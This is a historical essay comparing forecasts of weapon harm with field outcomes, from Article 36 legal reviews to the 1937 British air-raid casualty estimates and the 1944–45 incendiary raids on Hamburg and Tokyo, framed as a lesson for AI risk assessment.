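# How well forecasts of harm from new weapons matched what the weapons did, and what that says about AI risk assessment

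## What is a harm forecast for a new weapon, and how can it be checked?

A harm forecast is an estimate, made before a weapon is in use, of whom it will hurt, how many people and how badly. In *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods* (2006), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, traces to 1868 the idea that states should judge a weapon before they field it. That year, a group of states meeting in St Petersburg renounced small explosive projectiles and reserved the right to reach further agreements as science improved their armaments. Since then, harm forecasts have influenced what armies buy, which towns air forces bomb and which weapons treaties restrict. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) now make comparable estimates before they release a model.

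Checking a forecast requires field evidence, meaning data on the weapon's effects gathered where people used it rather than in tests. A forecast is overstated if it predicted more harm than occurred and understated if it predicted less.

### Who makes forecasts, and for what

Manufacturers and military laboratories run firing-range tests, mainly to find out whether a weapon works. They measure where rounds land, how many fail to explode and what a projectile does to a body. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017), a survey by a Stockholm peace research institute, describes a Belgian case in which ballistics specialists at the Royal Military Academy fire "non-lethal" projectiles at stand-ins for the human body and model the impact numerically. Government reviewers used the results to recommend guidelines for users, including safety distances. Such tests give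 good physical data but almost no information about who will be in the line of fire in a war.

Planners' casualty estimates come from staff officers and scientific advisers. They usually include a number, because a commander choosing between targets or a ministry deciding how many hospital beds to prepare needs one. They also start from a plan that specifies how many bombs will fall and roughly where.

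Doctors, weapons scientists and lawyers sometimes meet to judge what injuries a weapon would cause and whether hospitals could treat them. The ICRC cites a January 2001 meeting in Switzerland whose participants considered blast, projectile wounds and burns familiar, and asked for particularly rigorous reviews of weapons that injure in unfamiliar ways. Participants in such meetings tend to describe injuries without estimating how many people would suffer them. Government lawyers make their own forecasts during weapon reviews, the legal checks that a 1977 treaty requires.

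Officials' assurances and campaigners' warnings are aimed at the public and at parliaments. A minister who calls a new weapon precise wants consent for it, and a campaigner who calls it indiscriminate wants it restricted. Neither has much reason to give a figure, a date or a condition, so their claims are hard to check later. Some warnings concern weapons that few armies yet use. In June 2026 the International Committee of the Red Cross, acting here as an advocate, urged states to negotiate rules on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. It argued that the risks to civilians will be far harder to contain once armed forces deploy these weapons widely.

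### Five parts and one score

A complete forecast has five parts. Harm per use is the injury or damage that one bomb, shot or strike does. The failure rate is the share of weapons that do not work as designed. Scale of use is how many times armed forces use the weapon, and manner of use is whom they use it against, where, and under what rules. Response is what victims and governments do about the weapon, such as digging shelters or signing a treaty.

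The basic arithmetic has only two terms:

harm = number of uses × average harm per use

The other three parts affect harm by changing these two. A bomb that fails to explode hurts nobody on impact but may kill a farmer a year later, so a higher failure rate can lower harm per use at first and raise it later. Harm per use also depends on the manner of use, since the same bomb kills more people in a market than in a field. Response can change either harm per use, as when people leave a town, or the number of uses, which falls to zero if governments ban the weapon and obey the ban.

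The score is forecast harm divided by actual harm. A score of 1 means the forecast was right, 2 means it predicted twice the harm that occurred, and 0.5 means it predicted half. Total harm is the number of uses multiplied by the harm per use, so the score is the ratio for the number of uses multiplied by the ratio for harm per use, and errors in the two can cancel. Suppose planners expect an army to fire a new rocket 1,000 times and injure two civilians with each one. In the war, the army fires 4,000 rockets and injures an average of one civilian for every two fired. The forecast and actual totals are both 2,000 injuries, so the score is 1, even though the forecasts of the number of uses and the harm per use were each wrong by a factor of four.

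| | Forecast | Outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets fired | 1,000 | 4,000 | 0.25 |
| Civilians injured per rocket | 2 | 0.5 | 4 |
| Civilians injured in total | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1 |

The total is exactly right because the forecast put harm per rocket four times too high and the number of rockets four times too low. If planners used the same figure for harm per rocket in the next war and predicted the number of rockets correctly, they would overstate the injuries fourfold. An accurate total is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters understood the weapon, and the parts need separate scores wherever the field evidence allows.

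The ratio also breaks down when the outcome is zero, as it may be after a ban. It works only if the forecast includes a number. That number must also count the same thing as the outcome, but writers on war sometimes use "casualties" to mean only the dead and sometimes to mean the dead and wounded.

### The weapon review

The weapon review is the only forecast that international law requires. It is based on Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether the Protocol, or any other international law that binds the state, would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The article leaves the procedure to each state.

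The ICRC says a reviewer has to foresee only a weapon's "normal or expected use". A state need not analyse every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. That limit is sensible for a legal duty, but it weakens the review as a forecast, because the review relies on how the armed forces expect to use the weapon, and those expectations can change once a war starts.

Legal reviews of new weapons rely largely on forecasts of harm. The ICRC wants reviewers to consider a weapon's accuracy and failure rate, the area it covers, the danger it poses to civilians after its military purpose is over, the expected size of the wounds, and the likely death rates in the field and in hospital. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, German reviewers normally receive a technical description of a weapon's actual effects, its reliability and the risks that remain when soldiers use it as intended.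 Belgium's reviewers also consider what a weapon leaves behind, including unexploded devices.

Reviewers can approve a weapon with conditions instead of rejecting it. The ICRC advises this for a weapon with a very wide destructive radius, for example, because commanders may find it hard to use lawfully near civilians. The conditions then go into the rules of engagement. Dutch reviewers can approve, approve with conditions or reject, and they have approved very few weapons or ammunition types without conditions. In practice, then, much of a review's effect comes from limits on how the weapon is used, and its forecast holds only as long as troops follow those limits.

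According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), British reviews take place when the ministry commits money to developing a capability, when it commits to buying a particular weapon, and when the finished weapon enters service. There is little field evidence at any of these points. The ministry adds that the process can change for urgent purchases, where suppliers often develop or alter weapons in response to events on the battlefield.

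Few states are known to review new weapons. The ICRC could name nine in 2006. In her 2021 book *International Law and Weapons Review*, Natalia Jevglevskaja found at least twenty. Two of them, the United States and Israel, are not among the Protocol's 174 parties, so her list covers 18 of the 174, or about one in ten. The true share may be lower, because she includes Russia and Italy on the basis of their own statements in treaty talks.

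The best current figure is probably a little above twenty states. Rain Liivoja, a law professor, reported in the Lieber Institute's *AWS Legal Review Series* in March 2024 that Estonia and Finland had formalised their procedures, but Jevglevskaja's twenty already included Finland, so only Estonia is new. Buchan's *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (2026) gives "fewer than 20", but that number comes from The Strategist's *Keeping up with conflict* (2019) and is older than Jevglevskaja's. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) summarises a voluntary meeting in Geneva in March 2025 where government experts compared national practices. Other states may run reviews without announcing them, and some may rely on reviews by their suppliers' governments, although the ICRC holds that a buyer must do its own.

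Outsiders can rarely check the accuracy of the reviews that do take place. States party must tell each other about their procedures, but according to the ICRC, they have no duty to publish the findings. Belgium does not classify its reviews but restricts them to officials who need to know. The Netherlands does the same, citing operational information and manufacturers' proprietary data. There are exceptions. The ICRC reported in 2006 that most American reviews were unclassified and could be requested under the Freedom of Information Act. Liivoja writes that a handful of states appear to carry out reviews and even fewer have published any.

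Opening the files would solve only part of the problem, because a review decides whether a weapon is lawful and may not predict the total harm it will do. A lawful weapon can still do a great deal of harm. Outsiders could check the review's inputs, such as an assumed failure rate, if they could see them. The closest thing to a built-in check is the ICRC's advice that a state should review a weapon again when new evidence emerges about its performance or effects. Belgian and Dutch rules allow this, and in 2015 the Dutch extensively modified an earlier opinion after reconsidering it.

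### When a mismatch is no mistake

When a forecast disagrees with field evidence, the forecaster may have been wrong, or the disagreement may have one of several other explanations. Which explanation is right affects how much a bad score should count against the forecaster.

If governments act on a warning, the predicted harm may not occur. They can, for instance, restrict particular weapons, including incendiaries and blinding lasers, through protocols to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty. A warning that leads people to prevent the harm it predicts is a self-defeating forecast. The concept is legitimate, but anyone whose warning failed to come true can claim to have averted the disaster. Calling a forecast self-defeating therefore requires some evidence that the warning reached the people who acted and that they acted because of it. It also helps to check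 whether the predicted harm occurred in a place or period where nobody responded.

Ordinary people adapt to a new weapon without any treaty, by building shelters, sleeping outside the city or moving away. Some forecasts account for this by stating a condition, such as "if nobody leaves". A conditional forecast is wrong only if the condition holds and the harm does not occur.

The death count in the ratio is usually an estimate, made in wartime by officials who have other duties. If they record half the deaths, a perfect forecast scores 2 instead of 1.

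### The rail yards of 1944

A British and American bombing campaign of 1944 illustrates most of these difficulties. That spring the Allies attacked railway centres in occupied France and Belgium to hinder German movements before the Normandy landings. The expected civilian deaths were contentious from the start. According to *The War on the Rails* in Air & Space Forces Magazine, General Eisenhower's choice meant accepting up to 160,000 French casualties. Solly Zuckerman, a zoologist who had turned to studying bombing, advised the Allied air commanders and was the plan's leading scientific advocate. His papers contain both the forecasts and the later attempts to check them.

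Zuckerman corrected the drafts of *Estimates of Civilian casualties to be expected as a result of attacks* (1944), dated 6 April. *Completed list of targets, including those already attacked* (1944) lists the population at risk around each target, to the nearest thousand, and the expected deaths, to the nearest ten. Its heading includes the words "assuming no evacuation", so the forecast was explicitly conditional.

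The first check came within weeks, after ministers had discussed civilian deaths in the War Cabinet's Defence Committee. *Interim Report on Estimates of Fatal Casualties from Strikes* (1944), dated 25 April, covered yards attacked between 6 March and 11 April. It compared the estimated deaths with figures from sources in Vichy France, whose regime collaborated with Germany and had a strong motive to publicise French deaths from Allied bombs. It also related the estimates to where bombs were expected to fall and where observers had seen them fall. This separates errors about aim from errors about what a bomb does once it lands among houses.

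A fuller comparison followed in *Casualties among French civilians resulting from rail centre attacks* (1944). It covered raids on French rail yards from 6 March to 4 June by the Royal Air Force's Bomber Command, the Allied Expeditionary Air Force and the US Eighth Air Force, and took casualty figures from the headquarters records of the French civil defence service. Observed casualties were 46% of the estimate, which gives a score of 1/0.46, or about 2.2, so the forecast was too high. The analysts attributed part of the gap to evacuation. The 46% refers to estimates for the targets studied, so it shouldn't be applied to the 160,000.

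*A Comparison of casualties caused and expected in pre D-Day attacks* (1944), which also covered Belgium, offers a way to estimate the effect of evacuation. For yards that the Allies had hit five or more times, it gave the average number of people killed per ton of bombs in the first raid and in later ones. Most people are at home during the first raid on a town, as the forecast assumed, but fewer are there during later raids. The paper concluded that predictions had generally greatly exceeded actual casualties, and that evacuation mattered most in repeat attacks. It also listed targets where the forecast had been too low, which an overall figure of 46% does not show.

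Other errors had nothing to do with the French response. *Casualties to be expected in raids on railway targets in occupied territory* reassessed 26 targets that planners had given to the US Ninth Air Force. The earlier estimates were based on the share of bombs that Bomber Command was expected to drop wide of the target, although the Ninth would be doing the bombing. According to the note, the section of the Ministry of Home Security that calculated casualties had also received inadequate data.

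The people checking this forecast wanted a low death count because it would vindicate their own side's plan. Using French civil defence records gave some protection against that bias, but a service working in bombed towns could easily have missed bodies. If it recorded only three-quarters of the deaths, the score would fall from 2.2 to about 1.6. The original estimate would be correct only if the service had missed more than half of them.

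## How wrong were the pre-war forecasts of air raids on Britain?

In 1937 British planners estimated that sixty days of German bombing might kill 600,000 civilians and injure 1.2 million. In the whole of the Second World War, enemy action killed about 60,600 civilians in the United Kingdom and put about 86,000 in hospital. In *Problems of Social Policy* (1950), the official history of wartime social policy, Richard Titmuss used government files to trace the origins of the forecasts and compare them with events.

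### Where the numbers came from

Planners forecast casualties by multiplying the tons of bombs they expected by the casualties they expected from each ton. In his opening chapter, *The Expected Attack*, Titmuss traces both numbers to the First World War, when Germany dropped about 300 tons on the British Isles. Those raids caused 4,820 casualties, or 16 a ton, including 1,413 deaths. The ratio for London was much higher, at 52 casualties a ton in the sixteen night raids and 121 in the two daytime raids. In 1924 the Air Staff, the Royal Air Force's planners, settled on 50 casualties a ton for crowded cities and assumed that a third of them would be deaths.

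The London figure was unreliable. In *The Expected Consequences*, Titmuss shows that it came from 1,088 casualties and an estimated 21 tons of bombs, while a later official history gave 24.5 tons. British anti-aircraft shells caused 130 of the casualties, and another 28 people were hurt or killed in a rush for a shelter. Excluding these 158 people and using the higher tonnage gives 38 casualties a ton. Two raids accounted for more than 40% of the casualties. Jones (2015), in *Air-raid casualties in the First World War*, describes one bomb that killed 38 people when it hit a printing works in Long Acre whose basement was serving as a shelter.

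Titmuss also objected to using any constant casualty rate, because people leave a bombed city, as they left the French rail towns in 1944, and each later ton then falls among fewer people. By 1937 most senior officials in the civil departments no longer knew where the figure of 50 casualties per ton had come from, but they kept using it in their estimates.

In March 1938, during the Spanish Civil War, 42 tons of bombs on Barcelona reportedly caused 3,000 casualties, 1,000 of them fatal. Late that year the Home Office's Air Raid Precautions Department adopted a higher rate of 72 casualties a ton, made up of 24 people killed, 24 seriously injured and 24 slightly injured. It had no evidence for dividing the injured equally. About six months later the Home Office received figures for almost the whole war in Barcelona, covering 730 tons, which averaged 17.2 casualties a ton. Titmuss could not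 tell from the files whether all the officials who needed this figure saw it, or what they made of it.

The expected tonnage grew much faster. In the worst raid of 1918, three tons of bombs fell on London. In 1924 planners expected 100 tons on the first day of a war, falling to 50 a day. By 1937 the Air Staff expected 644 tons a day. It calculated that 1,710 German bombers could carry 2,250 tons, then subtracted a third for attacks on France and more for weather, defences and breakdowns. It added that the Germans, because of their supposed love of the colossal, might try to drop 3,500 tons in the first 24 hours. In March 1939 the Air Ministry expected an average of 700 tons a day for the first fortnight.

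### Checking the sum

The total of 1.8 million killed and injured came from the Committee of Imperial Defence, which coordinated British war planning. At 50 casualties a ton it implies 36,000 tons over sixty days, or 600 a day. Airminded's *The expected holocaust*, a blog post by the historian Brett Holman, combines the later and gloomier figures. He counted only people killed or seriously injured, which makes the Barcelona rate 48 a ton:

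3,500 tons on the first day + 59 days × 700 tons = 44,800 tons

44,800 tons × 48 = about 2.15 million people

No department is known to have published this total. Holman chose the most pessimistic rate and extended the 700 tons a day from a fortnight to two months, and he says this may be too high. The result is still close enough to the official 1.8 million to be a fair test of the planners' thinking.

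HyperWar's *Civilian Casualties caused in the United Kingdom by Bombing*, an appendix to the official history of Britain's air defence, gives the actual toll as 60,595 killed and 86,182 seriously injured, or 146,777 casualties. The total includes 403 casualties from German guns firing across the Channel and excludes service personnel. "Seriously injured" in practice means admitted to hospital. In *Civilian Casualties in Gt. Britain caused by enemy action during 1939–45*, Titmuss notes that some people admitted had minor injuries, while some badly hurt people never reached a hospital. He thought the injury figures were more likely too low than too high.

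The tonnage is less certain. Titmuss's *Weight of Bombs dropped on the United Kingdom during 1939–45* gives 70,995 metric tons, including 6,602 for flying bombs and rockets. The yearly figures add up to that total, but a misprint in the text makes the tonnage dropped by piloted aircraft 600 tons too high. Until September 1941 officials had no national count of bombs, so they multiplied estimated sorties by assumed loads. For seven heavy raids, German claims were 2.7 times the British estimates. The Home Secretary gave Parliament a figure of 12,745 tons for London (Hansard, 1946), close to Titmuss's 12,222, but both figures came from the Home Office, so their agreement is weak evidence that either is right.

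| | Forecast, 60 days | United Kingdom, 1939–45 | London, 1940–41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tons of bombs | 44,800 | 70,995 | 8,200 |
| Killed or seriously injured per ton | 48 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| Killed or seriously injured | 2,150,000 | 146,777 | 46,102 |

The forecast casualty total was almost 15 times the actual total for the whole war. The forecast tonnage was too low, at 0.63 times the actual tonnage, and the forecast casualties per ton were 23 times the actual rate. On these figures the casualty rate accounts for the entire error, but the comparison is poor because it sets two months of expected bombing against more than five years of actual bombing. It also applies a rate meant for crowded London to bombs that often fell on small towns and fields.

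London in 1940 and 1941 is a better test, because London was the target planners had in mind and these years include the Blitz, the heavy raids from September 1940 to May 1941. The forecast tonnage was 5.5 times too high and the forecast casualties per ton 8.5 times too high, so the forecast total casualties were about 47 times too high. If the German claims were right and London received 2.7 times as many tons, the tonnage error shrinks to a factor of two and the error in casualties per ton grows to a factor of 23. The total error stays the same, since nobody disputes the casualty count by anything like that much.

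In *Arithmetic of Stress*, Titmuss compared the forecasts with actual casualties, counting slight injuries as the planners had and using only the weight of high explosive. Night raids on large British cities caused 15 to 20 casualties a ton, against the 50 to 72 forecast. By that measure, the forecast rate was between two and a half and five times too high.

### Why the rate was too high

Precautions explain some of the gap. After a survey in south London in December 1940, the Ministry of Home Security estimated that deaths and serious injuries from medium-sized bombs would have halved if everyone close to a shelter had used it, but only about half did. Greater London's population also fell by 17% between mid-1939 and the end of that September as people left. Fear of raids drove much of this, so the forecast was partly self-defeating.

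But evacuation cannot explain an error this large. If a quarter of a city's people leave, casualties per ton should fall by roughly a quarter, which would cut the forecast of 50 to about 38. Barcelona, where British precautions played no part, had 17.2 casualties per ton, already close to what British cities later suffered. Even London's crowded districts had far fewer than 50. Between January and May 1941, casualties in the London region ranged from 2.9 a ton where fewer than five people lived on each acre to about 20 where more than forty did. The planners had taken rates from a few exceptionally bad raids and applied them to every ton. The German switch to night bombing also explains little. Daylight raids caused about 50% more casualties per ton than night raids, but the Air Staff had based its forecast on night raids.

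In June 1940 J. D. Bernal, a physicist, and F. Garwood, both working for the Ministry of Home Security, made a more careful forecast of what 500 bombers would do to Coventry. According to a later government book, the great raid of November 1940 exactly confirmed their estimate. Titmuss points out that only 330 bombers took part and that they dropped half the bombs the two men had assumed. If the casualties did match the estimate, each bomb did about twice the harm that Bernal and Garwood expected.

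The forecasts also left out homelessness, as almost everyone did. Planners had expected raids to destroy half a million houses in the first year and damage one to two million more. Bombing destroyed about 222,000 over the whole war, but by May 1944 it had damaged over three million, perhaps a quarter of them counted more than once. Titmuss concluded that planners had underestimated the damage to houses per ton of bombs. For every civilian killed, 35 people lost the use of their homes, at least for a time. About 2.25 million people were homeless at some point before June 1941, and the authorities had made little provision for them. The forecasts did not cover deaths caused by wartime living conditions either. Titmuss found about 6,500 more accidental deaths than usual among children and the elderly in the early war years, including deaths from falls in the blackout and babies suffocated in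 crowded beds.

### The breakdown that doctors expected

Officials feared panic at least as much as physical injuries. The army and police discussed bringing some 17,000 regular troops and 20,000 reserve constables into London to control the crowds they thought would try to flee. In October 1938 eighteen psychiatrists and other specialists told the Ministry of Health that psychiatric casualties might outnumber physical ones by three to one. Titmuss calculated that, on the government's casualty estimates, this meant three to four million cases of acute panic, hysteria and similar conditions within six months. The group wanted treatment centres in bombed districts, 24-hour clinics on the edges of cities, and mobile teams.

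This forecast was based on the casualty figures, so it repeated their error. About 295,000 civilians were killed or injured in the war, counting slight injuries. Three psychiatric cases for each would have come to about 885,000, but doctors found far fewer. According to *War on fear* (Burney, 2012), a few London hospitals had prepared wards for psychological casualties, but the emergency stations closed as reports from bombed areas kept describing an absence of "bomb neurosis". In April 1941, the doctor Doris Odlum wrote in *Some Wartime Problems of Mental Health* that it was a matter of universal surprise that most people showed so little nervous strain.

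Titmuss's statistics in *Argument of Strain* show that fewer people with neurotic illnesses attended hospitals and clinics during the raids. In a sample of more than 28,000 clinic cases from 1940 to 1942, psychiatrists linked only about 3% to air raids, and at least a third of those patients had a history of psychiatric trouble. Convictions for drunkenness halved between 1939 and 1942, and suicides among women fell by about a fifth from their pre-war level. The fall in suicides is weak evidence about the effect of bombing, because rates also fell in neutral Sweden and Switzerland during the First World War. As with the casualty rate, the government had better evidence before the war. In May 1939 a professor of psychiatry from Barcelona told the Ministry that the Spanish Civil War had brought no marked increase in acute mental illness.

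Some historians doubt that the raids did so little psychological harm. In a doctoral thesis on civilian neurosis, Croft (2016) found that doctors disagreed about how common it was, and that officials decided which reactions were "normal" partly for political reasons. According to the military museum Bodmin Keep, the social researcher Tom Harrisson wrote to the *British Medical Journal* in 1941 that doctors had missed an epidemic because people were ashamed to admit distress. In *Work for Air Raid Victims*, a welfare worker reported few new mental health problems in a Midland town after one very heavy raid, but 40% of the population had left before she arrived, possibly including the worst affected.

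Distress could also appear as physical illness. Durodie, Jones and colleagues, in *Civilian Morale During the Second World War*, found little evidence that psychiatric admissions rose appreciably, but noted that civilians had little to gain from going into hospital. They left open whether complaints such as unexplained indigestion increased. Titmuss himself cited research linking bombing to perforated stomach ulcers and warned that some psychological damage might surface only after the war.

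These objections weaken the claim that bombing caused few disorders, but they do much less to support the original forecast. Millions of people in acute panic would have stopped turning up for work, but the Ministry of Home Security found that absence after raids depended on damage to houses. Workers whose homes became permanently uninhabitable missed about six days on average. The forecast of mass breakdown was greatly overstated, though no count of psychological injuries is good enough to establish by how much.

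### Gas

Planners also prepared for poison gas. By the end of 1937 factories had made 19.5 million containers for gas masks. In its 1938 plans, the Air Raid Precautions Department assumed that a quarter of the bomb load would be gas, half high explosive and a quarter incendiaries. It called the use of gas "problematical", and when planning services that did not deal with gas, it counted the gas share as high explosive.

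Germany never dropped gas on British cities, so the forecast of gas attacks cannot be scored directly, and judging it depends on why no attack came. Gas masks may have made an attack look pointless, in which case the forecast helped prevent what it predicted. Home Office officials believed that Britain's gas defences were ahead of those of other European countries, and Titmuss supposed that Germany knew this, but neither point shows that the masks affected any German decision. Germany may instead have feared British retaliation, or the forecasters may have misjudged its intentions. The estimates of physical casualties covered only high explosive, so the war did not test any figure for harm per ton of gas either.

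The attention to gas led to the neglect of high explosive bombs. Five of the eight handbooks and memoranda that the department issued in 1935 and 1936 dealt with gas, and the government would not pay for research into high explosive bombs. By 1936 its scientists knew far more about gas, which Germany did not use, than about high explosive bombs, which caused most of the deaths.

### What the error cost and what it bought

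The forecasts affected hospital planning most. Early calculations put the need at 1 million to 2.8 million beds. According to Titmuss's *Preparations*, officials in the Ministry of Health's new hospital division privately disbelieved the Air Ministry's figures but did not feel competent to dispute them. The Cabinet committee settled on 300,000 beds because that was the most it thought the country could provide.

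To free those beds, hospitals sent home about 140,000 patients in roughly two days at the start of the war, 40,000 more than the government had intended. *Hospitals in Transition* describes people with operable cancer going home untreated and infectious tuberculosis patients returning to crowded houses with young children. No raids came for months, and the government paid London's voluntary hospitals £100,000 a week for beds meant to stay empty. Over the whole war, hospitals treated about 40% fewer civilian air-raid casualties than the patients they had sent home in those two days.

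The expected shortage of beds for the wounded did not occur during the Blitz. Officials had suggested that more than 400,000 casualties might be in hospital after four weeks of bombing. *Hospitals in Demand* gives a peak of 7,380 for September 1940, so the forecast was at least 54 times the actual number. From October 1940 to March 1941, at least 70,000 casualty beds stood empty while waiting lists of sick civilians grew.

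The money and effort did bring lasting improvements. By October 1939, according to the Science Museum Group's *The Emergency Medical Service*, the new state-run hospital scheme had access to nearly 1,000 operating theatres and had set up a national blood transfusion service. By mid-1940 it had added more than 100,000 beds and opened special centres for burns, fractures and head injuries. It also took in about 32,000 wounded and sick servicemen from the Continent that spring. The Socialist Health Association's *Health for All*, a critique from the time, argues that planning around exaggerated casualties preserved the country's two rival hospital systems, when the government might have combined all medical services in one scheme.

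Evacuation probably saved lives, although only 45% of the expected number left under the official scheme in the first exodus (Spectator, 1950). Up to June 1944, air raids put children in hospital at less than half the rate of women aged 15 to 64, which Titmuss attributed to evacuation. A forecast of 17 casualties a ton would still have justified moving children out of central London, where the casualty rate per head was about three times that of the outer boroughs. It would have been harder to justify emptying 140,000 hospital beds before any bombs had fallen. In *Hospitals for the Sick*, Titmuss tried to estimate how much harm the reserved beds did to other patients during the war, but gave up because no comprehensive figures existed.

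## Were the effects of incendiary weapons foreseen?

In March 1942 Frederick Lindemann, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, told the prime minister that bombing could make about a third of all Germans homeless by the middle of 1943. He based his figures on German raids on Hull, Birmingham and other British towns, the same raids that had just discredited an earlier forecast. His estimate covered every kind of bomb, but when the Royal Air Force (RAF) attacked whole towns at night, much of the damage came from incendiaries, which start fires.

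### A third of Germany

Lindemann reckoned that a ton of bombs on a built-up area destroyed 20 to 40 homes and turned 100 to 200 people out of them. An average bomber would drop about 40 tons before the RAF lost it, and factories would deliver some 10,000 bombers by mid-1943. He assumed that half the bombs would land on the 58 largest German towns, where 22 million people lived:

10,000 bombers × 40 tons × ½ = 200,000 tons

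200,000 tons × 100 to 200 people = 20 to 40 million people

Two other government scientists disputed Lindemann's forecast. Henry Tizard, who had overseen the early work on radar, expected fewer bombers and doubted that crews would find and hit the towns so often. Patrick Blackett, a physicist at the Admiralty, pointed out that Lindemann had counted every bomber's lifetime load of bombs as dropped by the deadline, even for bombers that would leave the factory only weeks before it. According to C. P. Snow's 1961 book *Science and Government*, Tizard thought Lindemann's forecast of homes destroyed was five times too high, Blackett thought it was six times too high, and the post-war survey showed it was ten times too high. Lindemann answered that he had meant only to show how much damage such a force could do. The RAF already had orders to attack towns, so his paper mainly defended an existing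 policy.

Later figures suggest that Lindemann greatly overestimated how many people each ton of bombs would make homeless. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey, a government study of the effects of bombing, found that air attack destroyed or heavily damaged 3.6 million German homes, about 20% of the total, and made 7.5 million people homeless. *The Case of Diminishing Marginal Returns to the Strategic Bombing of Germany* gives the RAF's tonnage on cities as 523,615 for the whole war. Even if those bombs had caused all the homelessness, each ton would have made about 14 people homeless, so Lindemann's rate was 7 to 14 times too high. American bombs caused some of the homelessness, so the true error was larger. Part of the error arose because many bombs meant for a city fell outside it.

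Lindemann also told Churchill that losing a house did more to break morale than losing friends or relatives. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal, whose survey of Hull and Birmingham he had drawn on, reported a few days later that they had found no panic in either town.

### Hamburg

In its May 1943 order to destroy Hamburg, Bomber Command estimated that this would take at least 10,000 tons of bombs. On the night of 27 July, in the second big RAF raid, thousands of fires in the crowded eastern districts merged. The column of hot air above them pulled in winds strong enough to uproot trees and drag people into the flames. Many others suffocated in their shelters. The week's raids killed roughly 35,000 to 40,000 people, most of them that night.

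British planners wanted large fires and had mapped German towns by how easily they would burn. They also had a precedent in the fires after the Tokyo earthquake of 1923. But before the Hamburg raid, nobody seems to have forecast a storm that would feed itself in this way, or how many people one would kill. Forecasts usually assumed a constant rate of damage per ton of bombs. That assumption could hardly have predicted the firestorm, because the rate jumped at Hamburg when hot dry weather, old tenements, closely grouped bombs and fire crews busy elsewhere in the city coincided. The RAF could not repeat the result at will, and it bombed Berlin through the following winter without starting a comparable firestorm.

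British forecasts erred in both directions. Lindemann greatly overstated what an ordinary ton of bombs would do, and nobody allowed for a night like the Hamburg firestorm. About a million people then left the city, and the next heavy raid, two nights later, killed far fewer.

### The replica houses at Dugway

In 1943 the US Army built two small groups of houses at Dugway Proving Ground in the Utah desert, one in German style and one in Japanese style, and dropped incendiaries on them. Architects who had worked in Germany and Japan designed the houses, and the Japanese rooms had straw floor mats. Testers graded each fire by whether a fire crew could still have controlled it after about six minutes. The M69, a six-pound bomb that threw out burning jellied petrol, was especially effective against the lightly built Japanese houses.

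General Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, had asked about using incendiaries against factories. Ralph (2006), in *Improvised Destruction*, writes that the officer who replied told him about the coming tests but did not mention that the targets would be copies of homes. The staff at Dugway knew that the British got better results by burning the housing around factories.

The trials gave a good estimate of how likely a bomb that landed in a house was to start a fire that people could not put out. They could not show how many bombs would land in houses, how fires in neighbouring blocks would behave, or what the residents would do. According to *Urban Area Attacks*, a chapter of the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the tests seemed to give scientific backing to what many people already believed about Japanese cities. An air intelligence study of October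 1943 then estimated that about 1,700 tons of M69s would burn out the industrial areas of Japan's twenty leading cities.

The estimate went to the Committee of Operations Analysts, a group of officers, economists, lawyers and bankers whom Arnold had asked to pick targets. According to the committee's own 1944 history, the estimate was that 1,690 tons of bombs on twenty cities with 16.6 million people would cut production by about 30%, and that recovery would take four to six months. The committee repeated the tonnage but would not vouch for it. It stressed that the figure counted only bombs that landed where they were needed, far fewer than the number dropped, and it doubted that anyone could express the effect on the Japanese war effort as a percentage. The Air Staff's operations branch thought the tonnage much too low, but nobody produced a figure that everyone accepted.

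The branch was right. On the night of 9 March 1945, 279 B-29 bombers dropped 1,665 tons of bombs on Tokyo alone, almost as much as had been allowed for twenty cities. The fires burned 15.8 square miles and about a quarter of the city's buildings.

Small raids were a poor guide to the damage a large raid would do. On 25 February bombers dropped a little over 400 tons on Tokyo from high altitude and burned about one square mile. Two weeks later four times the tonnage burned almost sixteen times the area. The bombers flew much lower in March, which grouped the bombs more tightly, and a strong wind was blowing. *It Made a Lot of Sense to Kill Skilled Workers* (Searle 2002) notes that planners knew test raids would teach them little, because many small fires that join do far more damage than the same fires apart. The planners had recommended March for the main attack because weather records showed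 that March and September were the best months for starting large fires.

### Six cities

In the summer of 1944 a subcommittee estimated the effects of the air force burning Tokyo, Yokohama, Kawasaki, Nagoya, Kobe and Osaka. The Committee of Operations Analysts included its conclusions in *Economic Effects of Successful Area Attacks on Six Japanese Cities* (1944), dated 4 September. Ralph quotes the minutes of later meetings, in which Colonel John F. Turner said the members were intrigued by the prospect of "complete chaos in six cities killing 584 000 people". The members expected the raids to destroy 70% of the housing and cut national output by about 15%, with little immediate effect on Japanese forces at the front. Planners also estimated that about 7.75 million people would lose their homes.

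The Tokyo police's count of the dead and homeless lets us compare the first raid with a second raid on the city five weeks later.

| | Deaths | Made homeless | Deaths per 1,000 made homeless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for six cities | 584,000 | 7,750,000 | 75 |
| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 83,793 | 1,008,005 | 83 |
| Tokyo, 13–14 April 1945 | 2,459 | 640,932 | 4 |

The forecast ratio of deaths to lost homes was slightly too low for the March raid and about twenty times too high in April. The police counted 40,918 injured in the March raid as well as the dead, which makes 75 casualties a ton. That is close to the British pre-war rate of 72, which had been very wrong for London.

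Most of the difference between the two raids is probably due to what people did between them. *Perdition* (2016), an article on the April raid, describes the exodus after the March raid, when 819,841 people left from three of Tokyo's stations between 13 March and 4 April. The authorities, who had prepared for a fifth of the damage that the March raid did, pulled down 143,120 buildings to make firebreaks. During the April raid, people ran to woods, cemeteries and ground that had already burned. The April bombers carried more bombs, 2,120 tons, including high explosive meant to keep firefighters away. The calmer weather must have helped too, but nobody has separated its effect from that of the evacuation. The demolitions displaced at least half a million people, nearly as many as the April fires did.

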